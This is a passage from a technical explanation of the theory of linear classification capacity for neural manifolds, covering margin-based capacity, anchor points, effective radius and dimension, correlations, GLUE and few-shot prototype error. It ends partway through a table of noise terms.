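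Each of these conditions uses up one dimension. If $P$ classes each vary in $D$ directions and their orientations are unrelated, the conditions use up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions available to $\mathbf{w}$. The classifier must separate $P$ points in the remaining $N-PD$ dimensions, so the number of separable dichotomies is $C(P,N-PD)$. The transition comes at $P=2(N-PD)$, which means that

$$\frac{P}{N}=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

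With $N=1000$ and $D=20$, the limit is 48.8 classes. Forty-eight classes use up 960 dimensions, and the remaining 40 are enough to separate almost every dichotomy of 48 points. Forty-nine classes leave 20 dimensions, enough to separate only about 10% of the dichotomies of 49 points, and fifty classes leave none.

Chung and colleagues use the two extremes to bound the capacity $\alpha=P/N$ of bounded classes of any shape that vary in $D$ directions:

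$$\frac12\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\;\le\;\frac12+D.$$

The bounds show that capacity stays proportional to the number of features even when each class contains infinitely many points. But the bounds are far apart. For $N=1000$ and $D=20$, they allow anywhere from 49 to 2,000 classes, and finding the actual number requires knowing the size of the classes.

### Line segments

The simplest classes between the extremes are line segments. Consider segments of half-length $R$, with centers at distance 1 from the origin and random directions. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, found that their capacity satisfies

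$$\frac1\alpha=\frac12+\frac2\pi\arctan R.$$

With 1,000 features, the limit falls from 2,000 segments at $R=0$ to 1,000 at $R=1$ and 667 as $R$ goes to infinity. At $R=1$, the vectors from the origin to a segment's two endpoints are perpendicular, so the endpoints are as unrelated as endpoints of different segments. Separating $P$ segments is then the same problem as separating $2P$ random points, which is why the limit is half its value at $R=0$.

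Rotondo and colleagues reached the same formula by extending Cover's count. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two endpoints as seen from the origin, a random hyperplane through the origin passes between them with probability $\theta/\pi$. Their result is equivalent to

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac12+\frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

and for the segments above $\theta=2\arctan R$. The inverse capacity is thus the value for a single point plus the chance that a random hyperplane cuts the class in two. The formula is an approximation for large $N$, but its error is already below 1% with five features.

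Each point in a class beyond the second adds another term, the probability that a random hyperplane separates it from the earlier points, given that the hyperplane leaves those points together. Radius and dimension both matter because a cut becomes more likely when the points of a class are moved farther apart or when points are added in new directions. Rotondo and colleagues checked the result for triangles by training linear classifiers on random examples and found excellent agreement.

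### Balls of radius $R$ in $D$ dimensions

Suppose next that each class is a solid ball of radius $R$ in its own $D$-dimensional flat subspace, again with its center at distance 1 from the origin. $R$ is therefore also the ratio of the radius to the center's distance from the origin. Random centers are nearly perpendicular, so they are about $\sqrt2$ apart, and dividing the radius by the distance between centers instead would give about $R/\sqrt2$. $R$ is measured to the edge of the ball, whereas the root-mean-square radius of a uniformly filled ball is $R\sqrt{D/(D+2)}$, or about $0.95R$ for $D=20$.

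If the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has length $\sqrt N$ and a random direction, the scores of the centers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The projections of $\mathbf{w}$ onto the $D$ directions of a ball are also standard normal, and they form a vector of length about $\sqrt D$. The lowest-scoring point of the ball lies at distance $R$ from the center, in the direction opposite to this vector, so its score is about $R\sqrt D$ below the center's.

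For the whole ball to be on the correct side, the center must clear the hyperplane by at least that much. Separating balls thus resembles separating their centers with a margin of

$$\kappa=R\sqrt D.$$

The margin is measured in standard deviations of a center's score. Dividing it by $\sqrt N$ converts it to a distance in the activation space.

A ball of fixed radius becomes harder to separate in more dimensions, even though none of its points lies farther from the center. Each additional direction gives $\mathbf{w}$ another component inside the ball's subspace, and the worst point is displaced against all of these components at once. The best readout for a given dichotomy is not random, but the estimate holds when $R$ is small because each ball then has little effect on how the readout is oriented relative to the ball's own directions.

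### From margin to capacity

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how many random points a hyperplane can separate with a required margin $\kappa$. The capacity $\alpha_0(\kappa)$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)}=\int_{-\infty}^{\kappa}(\kappa-t)^2\,\varphi(t)\,dt=(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

A rough argument, close to one that Chung and colleagues give, shows where the integral comes from. Let $t$ be the score that a point would get from the part of the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ that doesn't come from that point, counted as positive if it is on the correct side. If $t\ge\kappa$, nothing needs to change. If not, the classifier must raise the score by the shortfall $\kappa-t$, which it can do by adding $\kappa-t$ times the point, with the sign of its label, to $\mathbf{w}$. Random points are nearly perpendicular,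 so the squared lengths of these additions sum to the squared length of $\mathbf{w}$, which is $N$. At capacity, $P$ times the average squared shortfall therefore equals $N$. With $\kappa=0$, half of the points fall short and the average squared shortfall over all points is 1/2, which gives $P=2N$, in agreement with Cover.

For balls, the classifier adds a multiple of each ball's worst point instead of its center. That point has a squared length of $1+R^2$. Adding $\lambda$ times the point raises its own score by $\lambda(1+R^2)$ and adds $\lambda^2(1+R^2)$ to the squared length of $\mathbf{w}$. Making up a given shortfall therefore costs less by a factor of $1+R^2$, and the inverse capacity is

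$$\frac1\alpha\approx\frac{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}{1+R^2},\qquad \kappa=R\sqrt D.$$

If $R=0.1$ and $D=20$, then $\kappa=0.447$, the numerator is 0.969, and dividing by 1.01 gives 0.959. The capacity is 1.043 classes per feature, or 1,043 classes for 1,000 features. The table gives the number of classes for other radii and dimensions, again with $N=1000$.

| $R$ | $D$ | $\kappa=R\sqrt D$ | Inverse capacity | Classes |
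|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1,043 |
| 0.22 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 546 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 1.34 | 2.54 | 394 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 3.58 | 8.41 | 119 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.47 | 10.50 | 95 |
| 1.6 | 20 | 7.16 | 14.66 | 68 |
| No limit | 20 | No limit | 20.50 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1,035 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 7.16 | 31.83 | 31 |

The row without a limit comes from the exact result for subspaces. The approximation would give 50 classes for that row, because it leaves out balls that lie entirely within the hyperplane.

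The approximation treats the length of $\mathbf{w}$'s projection as exactly $\sqrt D$, though the length varies a little from ball to ball. Averaging over this variation changes the other entries in the table by less than half a percent. At $R=1$, Chung and colleagues show that the capacity is exactly $2/(D+1)$ for any $D$, which also gives 95 classes. The classes would have the same capacity if each consisted of $D+1$ unrelated points.

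A variant of the approximation divides the margin itself by $\sqrt{1+R^2}$ before applying Gardner's formula. It gives 114 classes instead of 119 at $R=0.8$ and $D=20$, so published values can differ slightly depending on the version used.

### Where size starts to matter

Capacity begins to fall steeply when $R$ is around $1/\sqrt D$, the radius at which $\kappa=1$. For $D=20$, this radius is 0.22, and capacity is about a quarter of its value for single points. For $D=80$, capacity drops by the same factor at a radius of 0.11. A high-dimensional class can therefore be small compared with the distance between centers and still greatly reduce a layer's capacity.

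Below the crossover, how hard the classes are to separate depends almost entirely on the product $R\sqrt D$. Halving the radius therefore makes up for quadrupling the dimension, as a comparison of the rows with 1,043 and 1,035 classes shows.

Above the crossover, the trade-off breaks down. When $\kappa$ is large, the capacity is roughly

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

The effect of radius levels off as the radius grows, but the effect of dimension does not. Starting from $R=0.8$ and $D=20$, doubling the radius lowers the number of classes from 119 to 68, while quadrupling the dimension lowers it to 31, although both changes double $R\sqrt D$. So for large classes, reducing the dimension can raise capacity much more than reducing the radius. With $D=20$, even shrinking infinitely large classes to $R=1$ only doubles the capacity.

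As the balls grow, they also constrain the readout differently. At capacity with $D=20$ and $R=0.1$, about a third of the balls lie clear of the hyperplane and do not constrain the readout. At $R=0.8$, only about 2 in 10,000 lie clear, and nearly every ball touches the hyperplane at one point. Making the readout orthogonal to all the directions of a ball uses up $D$ dimensions, so this is worthwhile for a sizable fraction of the balls only when $R$ is comparable to $\sqrt D$, or about 4.5 for $D=20$.

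Simulations by Chung and colleagues closely matched the theory for segments and balls, even with only 200 features for the segments. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) defines a capacity for regression, where the readout predicts a continuous quantity instead of a side of the hyperplane. This capacity also falls as the dimension grows and as the radius grows relative to the centers' distance from the origin.

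### What the assumptions exclude

The ball formula assumes random centers and orientations. In a trained network, the centers of similar classes may point in similar directions, which usually makes separation harder. Classes may also vary in the same directions, which makes separation easier. If all the subspace-filling classes with $D=20$ shared the same 20 directions, the readout would have to be orthogonal to only those 20, and the limit for 1,000 features would rise from 49 classes to 1,960. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the theory's assumptions led to crude approximations in its early applications to real data, which motivated a newer version of capacity computed from the data.

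All classes in the table also have the same size and shape. Chung and colleagues show that the inverse capacity of a mixture is the average of the classes' inverse capacities. If half of the classes have $R=0.1$ and half have $R=0.8$, all with $D=20$, the average inverse capacity is 4.69 and the limit is 213 classes. Averaging the two capacities directly would give 581. The harder classes largely determine the limit because each constrains the weight vector much more. For classes that are not balls, a radius and dimension computed from anchor points can replace $R$ and $D$.

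Capacity describes a typical dichotomy with random labels, which may be quite unlike the one a user cares about. A dichotomy that follows the structure of the classes can be easy even when most random dichotomies of the same classes are impossible. For example, separating animals from vehicles can be easy if the centers of the animal classes are close together and far from those of the vehicle classes.

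The theory also assumes that there are many classes and many features, and that $D$ stays fixed as their numbers grow. This limit makes the transition sharp, but it also means that capacity measures how crowded the feature space is with classes and is of little use for judging a single pair. Two subspace-filling classes with $D=20$ leave 960 of 1,000 dimensions free, so a hyperplane can almost always separate them. The requirement that $D$ be much smaller than $N$ seems less important in practice. Chung and colleagues built ellipsoids with the axis lengths of one ImageNet class in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The ellipsoids varied in 1,023 of 1,024 dimensions, but simulations still agreed with the theory.

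Finally, the theory allows the classifier no errors. A normally distributed class has no outer edge, so if every possible member counts, it fills its whole subspace however small its variance is. A classifier could get 99.9% of such a class right even though the class is inseparable under the theory.

### Unequal label fractions

A detector for one class, such as dogs, has to separate that class from all the others, which is a much less even split than half of the classes on each side. Let $f$ be the fraction of classes on the smaller side. Gardner (1987) calculated the capacity for patterns whose two possible values are unequally common, and found that it rises with the imbalance.

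The gain comes from the offset $b$. With balanced labels and centers spread evenly around the origin, moving the hyperplane away from the origin doesn't help. With unequal labels, it can move toward the smaller side. Most classes then lie on the correct side without any adjustment of the weights, and only the few on the smaller side need to be pushed across. In effect, the offset adds to the required margin for the smaller side and subtracts from it for the larger side:

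$$\frac{1}{\alpha(f)}=\min_b\left[\frac{f}{\alpha(\kappa+b)}+\frac{1-f}{\alpha(\kappa-b)}\right].$$

The functions on the right are the capacities for balanced labels at the given margins, and $\kappa$ is any margin required beyond the effect of the classes' size. With $\kappa=0$ and 1,000 features, the formula gives a limit of 2,000 single points at $f=0.5$, about 3,900 at $f=0.1$ and about 19,000 at $f=0.01$. As $f$ approaches 0, the capacity grows as $1/(f|\ln f|)$.

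Reducing $f$ also helps with classes of moderate size. For balls with $R=0.8$ and $D=20$, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the limit from 119 classes to roughly 2,100.

For very large classes, however, the gain almost disappears, because the readout must still be orthogonal to all their directions of variation, whatever the offset. In the limit of unbounded classes with $D=20$, reducing $f$ to 0.01 raises the number of classes only from 48.8 to 49.9.

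Chung and colleagues found that the effect of unequal labels on capacity depends mainly on $fR^2$, where $f$ is the fraction of classes with the less common label and $R$ is the manifold's radius divided by its center's distance from the origin. Unequal labels raise the capacity substantially when $fR^2$ is well below 1, but this advantage disappears when it is well above 1. The transition occurs at a radius of about $R = 10$ when one class in a hundred has the less common label, and about $R = 100$ when one in ten thousand does.

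## Effective radius and dimension of irregular and correlated classes

The capacity formula for balls needs a radius and a dimension, but the activation vectors of a real class rarely fill a ball. Estimating both numbers from the covariance matrix can give badly wrong values. Suppose 99 of a class's 100 points lie at one spot and the last lies 1 unit away. The root-mean-square radius is about 0.10, because nearly all the points are close to their average. But a hyperplane has the whole class on one side only if both ends are on that side. For linear separation, the class is therefore equivalent to a segment with half-length 0.5, however many points lie at each end.

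The participation ratio can mislead in the same way. Three shapes in 20 dimensions show this: the surface of a ball, the corners of a cube, and a cross made of 40 points, one at each end of 20 perpendicular axes. In each shape, every point lies at distance $R$ from the center and the variance is $R^2/20$ in every direction, so all three have the same covariance matrix, the same radius and a participation ratio of 20. Yet under a random weight vector with a standard normal component along each axis, the lowest score is on average $4.4R$ below the center's score for the ball, $3.6R$ for the cube and $2.2R$ for the cross. The cross therefore needs the least room, but this can't be determined from the covariance matrix.

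### Anchor points

A maximum-margin classifier for individual points depends only on its support vectors, which are points lying exactly on the margin. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of them. Chung and colleagues extend this idea to whole classes by writing the weight vector as

$$\mathbf{w}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\lambda_\mu\,y_\mu\,\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_\mu,\qquad \lambda_\mu\ge 0,$$

with one vector $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_\mu$ from the convex hull of each class. This vector is the anchor point of the class. Replacing every class by its anchor point would leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged. A class that lies clear of the margin has $\lambda_\mu=0$ and does not affect the solution.

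An anchor point can be a weighted average of activation vectors, so the network may never have produced it. For example, if the margin touches a class along the edge between two points and the solution weights them 3 to 1, the anchor point lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second. If a whole class lies flat in the margin hyperplane, its anchor point can be deep inside the class's convex hull. The anchor point also moves when other classes move or change sides, so the theory uses its distribution.

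Chung and colleagues show that, for many randomly oriented classes, this distribution can be computed one class at a time. They use the center's distance from the origin as the unit of length and describe each point of a class by its $D$ within-class coordinates $\mathbf{s}$ and a last coordinate of 1 for the center.

1. Draw a vector $(\mathbf{t},t_0)$ of $D+1$ independent standard normal numbers. It stands for the scores that a readout built from all the other classes would give along this class's axes and center.
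2. Find the closest vector $(\mathbf{v},v_0)$ that puts the whole class on the correct side, meaning that $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{s}+v_0\ge 0$ for every point. This is a quadratic program, in which a computer minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints.
3. The change from $(\mathbf{t},t_0)$ to $(\mathbf{v},v_0)$ always equals $\lambda(\tilde{\mathbf{s}},1)$ for some $\lambda\ge 0$ and some $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}$ in the hull. Record $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}$ as the anchor point. If no change is needed, record the lowest-scoring point of the class.
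4. Repeat with new draws and average.

The average squared length of the change is the inverse capacity.

A segment from $s=-1$ to $s=1$ illustrates the procedure. If the draw is $t=1$ and $t_0=0.2$, the end at $-1$ has a score of $-0.8$, which is on the wrong side. The closest acceptable vector is $(0.6,0.6)$. The change is $(-0.4,0.4)$, or $0.4$ times $(-1,1)$, so the anchor point is the end at $-1$ and the squared change is 0.32. If the draw is $t=0.3$ and $t_0=-1$, the closest acceptable vector is $(0,0)$, which puts the entire segment in the hyperplane. The change is $(-0.3,1)$, so the anchor point is inside the segment, at $-0.3$. The squared change averages exactly 1 over all draws, which agrees with the capacity of one segment per feature at this size.

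### Effective radius and effective dimension

From the recorded anchor points, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius $R_M$ and an effective dimension $D_M$:

$$R_M^2=\big\langle\|\tilde{\mathbf{s}}\|^2\big\rangle,\qquad D_M=\left\langle\left(\mathbf{t}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{s}}}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{s}}\|}\right)^2\right\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the average over draws. $R_M$ is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the center, divided by the center's distance from the origin. For the segment above it is 0.90 instead of 1, because a quarter of the draws put the anchor point inside the segment. $D_M$ measures how close the anchor point's direction from the center is to being opposite the random vector $\mathbf{t}$. In a ball, some point always lies exactly opposite $\mathbf{t}$, so $D_M$ is the average squared length of $\mathbf{t}$, which is $D$. In a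 class with few points, the anchor point can't match that direction as well, so $D_M$ is lower.

Substituting $R_M$ and $D_M$ for the radius and dimension in the ball formula approximates capacity well for classes of any shape. Chung and colleagues found that an effective dimension of about 5 is high enough for the approximation to be good.

When a class is small compared with its center's distance from the origin, putting it on the correct side hardly changes the within-class part of the draw. The anchor point is then the point with the lowest score under $\mathbf{t}$, so $D_M$ is easy to calculate for the three shapes. The last column gives the limit for $R=0.1$ and 1,000 features.

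| Shape | Participation ratio | Effective dimension | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | 20 | 1,043 |
| Corners of a cube | 20 | 13.1 | about 1,170 |
| Cross of 40 points | 20 | 4.9 | about 1,440 |

For the cross, the anchor point is the tip of whichever axis has the largest component of $\mathbf{t}$, and the other 19 axes don't constrain the readout on that draw. The effective dimension is the average square of the largest of 20 normal components, which is 4.9. A small class can therefore have an effective dimension far below its participation ratio.

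The gap comes from corners and doesn't appear in smooth shapes. Chung and colleagues studied ellipsoids with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When such an ellipsoid is small, its effective dimension equals its participation ratio, about 14.

As the ellipsoid grows, its effective dimension rises even though its shape stays the same. The formulas give a dimension of 19 when the long half-axes equal the center's distance from the origin, and 192 when they are ten times that distance. The effective radius grows only from 0.76 to 1.10 over the same range. The readout can easily tilt away from a few long axes, so the many short axes come to matter most. A change in effective dimension from one layer to the next therefore doesn't prove that the shape of the class has changed.

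### Correlated centers and axes

The calculation so far assumes that the classes have unrelated orientations, which is often untrue of real data. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) worked out how correlations between centers and between axes change capacity.

Their simplest case is a set of spheres in which every pair of centers has correlation $\rho_c$ and every pair of corresponding axes has correlation $\rho_a$. The capacity equals that of uncorrelated spheres with radius

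$$R'=R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_a}{1-\rho_c}}.$$

Center correlation has the same effect as moving the classes toward the origin, and axis correlation has the same effect as shrinking them.

This is because each center is the sum of a part that all classes share and a part specific to its class. The shared part adds the same amount to every class's score, so in a random dichotomy only the class-specific part, which has length $\sqrt{1-\rho_c}$, helps put a class on its assigned side. Shared axes help, as they do for classes that fill whole subspaces, because the readout needs to be orthogonal to the shared directions only once. The variation that remains is $\sqrt{1-\rho_a}$ times its original size.

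Correlations can greatly change how many classes can be separated. With 1,000 features, the limit for uncorrelated balls with $R=0.8$ and $D=20$ is 119 classes. A center correlation of 0.75 doubles the radius in the formula to 1.6, which lowers the limit to 68. Adding an axis correlation of 0.75 restores it to 119. If the axes are completely shared, the spheres are as easy to separate as single points.

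For classes of general shape, the random draws for different classes must have the same correlations as the centers and axes, with signs that depend on the dichotomy. The best correction for one class then depends on the corrections for the others, so a single minimization has to cover all the classes.

Cohen and colleagues had used a method that needed less computation in their study of image networks. They looked for a few directions that the centers have in common, projected them out, and applied the uncorrelated theory to what remained. The method discards the centers' positions along those directions, including any differences that a readout could use. It also leaves behind correlations spread over many directions, and it isn't designed to account for shared axes.

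Wakhloo and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without class labels. They used few enough points to measure capacity directly by simulation. Projecting out the shared directions greatly overestimated the capacity of the later layers, while the new calculation was accurate. The error matters for any claim that classes become easier to separate with depth, because it was largest in the layers where capacity should be highest.

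### Counting the features that a readout needs

A later framework, GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), drops the assumption of infinitely many random classes and instead counts how many features a readout needs to separate the measured clouds. To find this critical number, $N_{\text{crit}}$, Chou and colleagues project $P$ clouds onto a random $n$-dimensional subspace and check whether a hyperplane through the origin can still separate the two sides of a dichotomy. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest $n$ for which this succeeds at least half the time, and the capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$.

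$N_{\text{crit}}$ can differ between two layers in which the best possible classifier does equally well. *Two Speeds of Learning* illustrates this with two Gaussian classes in a plane. Their centers lie at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ on the horizontal axis, and both have standard deviation $\sigma_1$ horizontally and $\sigma_\perp$ vertically. The best classifier looks only at the horizontal coordinate and has accuracy $\Phi(\mu/\sigma_1)$, whatever the vertical spread. After projection onto a line at angle $\theta$, the best accuracy is

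$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_\perp^2\tan^2\theta}}\right).$$

With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma_1=1$, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. A readout 60 degrees from the best direction is right 97.6% of the time for $\sigma_\perp=0.1$, 84% for $\sigma_\perp=1$ and 59% for $\sigma_\perp=5$. Increasing $\sigma_\perp$ leaves fewer directions that separate the classes, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ rises. A well-trained readout can still find the best direction, but one trained on little data may not.

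GLUE computes $N_{\text{crit}}$ without trying out projections. For each dichotomy and each random vector $\mathbf{t}$, which now has one component per feature, a quadratic program finds the weight vector closest to $\mathbf{t}$ that separates all the clouds. The program also returns a weight for every data point, which is zero for points that don't constrain the solution. The anchor point of a class is the average of its points, weighted by these values. Because the program handles all the clouds together, the result accounts for their correlations without a separate correction.

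Let $a$ be the squared length of the projection of $\mathbf{t}$ onto the space spanned by the anchor points. A standard normal vector projected onto a $k$-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of $k$, so $a$ acts as a count of the dimensions the classes take up. The average of $a$ is $N_{\text{crit}}$.

GLUE then splits each anchor point into its average over draws, $\mathbf{s}_0$, and a deviation $\mathbf{s}_1$. This average can lie far from the ordinary center of the class. In the example with 99 points at one spot and one point elsewhere, it is about halfway between the two spots if the class is small. Two more quantities use the deviations. For a single class they are

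$$b=\frac{(\mathbf{s}_1\cdot\mathbf{t})^2}{\|\mathbf{s}_1\|^2},\qquad c=\frac{(\mathbf{s}_1\cdot\mathbf{t})^2}{\|\mathbf{s}_0\|^2+\|\mathbf{s}_1\|^2},$$

and for several classes matrices take the place of the squared lengths. Chou and colleagues define the effective dimension, effective radius and utility from the averages of $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\langle b\rangle}{P},\qquad R_{\text{eff}}^2=\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle b\rangle-\langle c\rangle},\qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle a\rangle}.$$

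Combining them gives

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

For an uncorrelated sphere whose radius is $R$ times its center's distance from the origin, $c$ equals $b$ times $R^2/(1+R^2)$, and the formula for $R_{\text{eff}}$ gives $R$.

Utility, the least intuitive of the three, is roughly the share of the required features due to variation within the classes rather than to the positions of their centers. It is close to 1 for large classes, where the formula reduces to the approximation $(1+R^{-2})/D$ for the capacity of large balls, and 0 for classes that have shrunk to points, which have no variation.

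For balls in 20 dimensions with $R=0.8$, the capacity is 0.119 and $(1+R^{-2})/D$ is 0.128, so the utility, which is their ratio, is 0.93. At $R=0.1$ the utility is 0.21. Shrinking the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies $1+R^{-2}$ by 99, but capacity rises only from 1.04 to 1.86 because it can't exceed 2, and the utility falls to 0.004. A low utility thus suggests that a network has compressed its classes beyond the point where compression helps much to separate them. Higher utility means better separability only if the radius and dimension stay the same.

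Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, tested the measures on pairs of synthetic round Gaussian clouds with known geometry, each with 200 points in 1,000 dimensions. As they varied the clouds' dimension from 2 to 10 and radius from 0.8 to 2, the effective dimension and radius followed the true values. They then fixed the dimension at 4 and the radius at 1 and raised the center and axis correlations from 0 to 0.8. Center correlation lowered capacity and, when strong, increased the effective radius. Axis correlation raised capacity and, when strong, reduced the effective dimension.

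These checks cover only round clouds of moderate or large radius. Irregular classes and classes of small radius, where utility matters most, remain untested. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes alignment between the axes of different classes as lowering capacity, but alignment raises capacity in both the synthetic clouds and the theory of Wakhloo and colleagues.

### Classifiers that make errors

Capacity assumes a classifier that gets every point right, but practical classifiers usually trade some training errors for a wider margin. Cohen and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Soft-margin classification of object manifolds*, extended the theory to these soft-margin classifiers. Such a classifier minimizes

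$$\|\mathbf{w}\|^2+\gamma\sum_{\mu}\xi_\mu^2,$$

where $\xi_\mu\ge 0$ is the amount by which class $\mu$ may fall short of a required score of 1, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for falling short. Cohen and Sompolinsky compare two ways of applying this to a class.

The first applies the requirement only to the class center during training. For spheres, the error on points drawn from the classes then depends on the radius $R$ but not on the dimension $D$. The readout has no special orientation relative to a class's own axes, so moving from the center to a random point of the sphere adds noise to the score with a variance proportional to $R^2$, whatever $D$ is. Raising the dimension at a fixed radius therefore makes it harder to classify every point correctly, but it doesn't change this simple classifier's error rate. The best penalty is about $1/(R^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance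 of any further noise in the inputs.

The second way applies the requirement to the worst point of each class, and here dimension matters again. There is a limit on the number of classes per feature, beyond which the best solution is a weight vector of zero, which is useless. For balls in many dimensions, this soft limit is about

$$\alpha_{\text{soft}}\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

This is the GLUE formula with utility set to 1. For such balls, utility is therefore roughly the capacity without errors divided by the capacity with errors.

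With $R=0.25$ and $D=10$, the soft limit is about 1.7 classes per feature, compared with 0.7 for perfect separation. Just below the soft limit, the theory predicts that half of the classes contain at least one misclassified point, but only about 23% of points are misclassified. A readout can therefore classify most points correctly even when the layer is well past its capacity for perfect separation.

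Cohen and Sompolinsky predict errors for irregular clouds by computing the effective radius and dimension from anchor points and inserting them into the theory for spheres. On point clouds sampled from ellipsoids, the predicted error rates matched simulations, both on the original points and after adding noise. But the noisy points were copies of the training points, so the match doesn't show that the theory can predict errors on new images of a class. The theory also doesn't yet cover classes whose centers are correlated.

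The same study shows that effective dimension can depend strongly on the number of points. It leveled off as points were added to clouds sampled from a 10-dimensional ellipsoid, but kept growing at about 0.6 per point for unstructured random clouds, which would give 30 for 50 points. Chou and colleagues use 50 images per class in their GLUE analyses, and *Two Speeds of Learning* uses 30 points, so their effective dimensions aren't directly comparable.

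### Do the measures predict separability only by construction?

Effective dimension and capacity are computed from the same anchor points, so some relation between them is guaranteed. If effective dimension falls from layer to layer while capacity rises, this does not by itself show that lower dimension makes the classes easier to separate.

The problem is worst for GLUE, because its formula is an exact identity. Substituting the definitions gives

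$$\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}=\langle b\rangle\cdot\frac{\langle a\rangle}{\langle c\rangle}\cdot\frac{\langle c\rangle}{\langle b\rangle}=\langle a\rangle=N_{\text{crit}}.$$

Both $b$ and $c$ cancel, so the formula would hold even if they were arbitrary positive numbers unrelated to geometry. Its accuracy on real data is therefore not evidence that $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures a dimension or $R_{\text{eff}}$ a radius. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the synthetic clouds. This objection applies less to the older version from Chung and colleagues, because replacing a class by a ball is an approximation that could fail, and simulations have tested it.

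One reply is that the measures are meant to split capacity into causes, not to predict it, since GLUE already computes it. Balls with $R=0.8$ in 20 dimensions and balls with $R=0.3$ in 90 dimensions both have a limit of about 120 classes for 1,000 features. Capacity alone doesn't distinguish them, but they would behave differently in few-shot learning, where higher dimension helps.

The split between radius and dimension isn't unique. Wakhloo and colleagues treat axis correlation as a reduction in radius, while in GLUE it appears mainly as a reduction in effective dimension. Both descriptions give the same capacity, so a claim that a network improved "because its dimension fell" depends partly on which definitions the researcher chose.

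A stronger reply is to test the measures on outcomes that don't enter their definition. One such outcome is the error rate of soft-margin classifiers, though the predictions come from closely related theory. Accuracy on unseen data is a more demanding test. Chou, Le and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network after a single training step, capacity and accuracy on new inputs rise together as the learning rate increases, and each determines the other. The proof applies in the limit of very large networks and datasets, for normally distributed inputs whose labels depend on one hidden direction. It uses the capacity for single points labeled according to the task, so it doesn't show how radius and dimension separately relate to accuracy.

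The accuracy of linear probes on new classes is the clearest case of a result that the definitions don't guarantee. In the experiments of Chou and colleagues, networks with a higher effective dimension on their training classes tended to do better on new ones, although in the formula a higher dimension makes classes harder to separate. But several simpler measures, including the participation ratio, predicted these results about as well, so the finding supports the use of class geometry more than the use of anchor points in particular.

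## The signal-to-noise ratio and learning from a few examples

Capacity and linear probes assume the classifier has plenty of labeled points. With only a handful per class, it can't learn the shape of each class's cloud of points. A prototype classifier needs only the average of each class's examples, called the prototype, and assigns a new point to the class with the nearest prototype. The boundary between two prototypes is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, so the classifier is linear. Sorscher and colleagues derived this classifier's error from the distance between the centers and the radius, dimension and orientation of the classes.

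### Deriving the error

Two classes have centers $\mathbf{c}_a$ and $\mathbf{c}_b$, covariance matrices $C_a$ and $C_b$, and total variances $R_a^2$ and $R_b^2$. The classifier receives $m$ examples of each. The prototype of class $a$ is $\mathbf{c}_a+\mathbf{e}_a$, where the error $\mathbf{e}_a$ is the average deviation of the $m$ examples from $\mathbf{c}_a$. This error has mean zero and covariance $C_a/m$. A test point from class $a$ is $\mathbf{c}_a+\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is its deviation from $\mathbf{c}_a$.

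Let $h$ be half the difference between the test point's squared distances to the wrong prototype and the right one. The classifier is correct when $h>0$. With $\boldsymbol\Delta=\mathbf{c}_a-\mathbf{c}_b$, multiplying out gives

$$h=\tfrac12\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|^2+\tfrac12\left(\|\mathbf{e}_b\|^2-\|\mathbf{e}_a\|^2\right)+\boldsymbol\Delta\cdot\mathbf{u}-\boldsymbol\Delta\cdot\mathbf{e}_b+\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_a-\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_b.$$

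The squared length of $\mathbf{u}$ appears in both distances and cancels. The first term is constant, and the second averages $(R_b^2-R_a^2)/2m$. The last four average to zero, because the test point and the examples are independent. They are the noise, and their variances add up if the clouds are symmetric about their centers. Dividing $h$ by $R_a^2$ makes every quantity a pure number:

| Noise term | Origin | Variance |
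|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_a$ | Test variation times error in the right prototype | $1/(mD_a)$ |
| $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_b$ | Test variation times error in the wrong prototype | $O_{ab}/m$ |
| $\boldsymbol\Delta\cdot\mathbf{e}_b$ | Error in the wrong prototype along the line between the centers | $O_b/m$ |
| $\boldsymbol\Delta\cdot\mathbf{u}$ | Test variation along the same line | $O_a$ |

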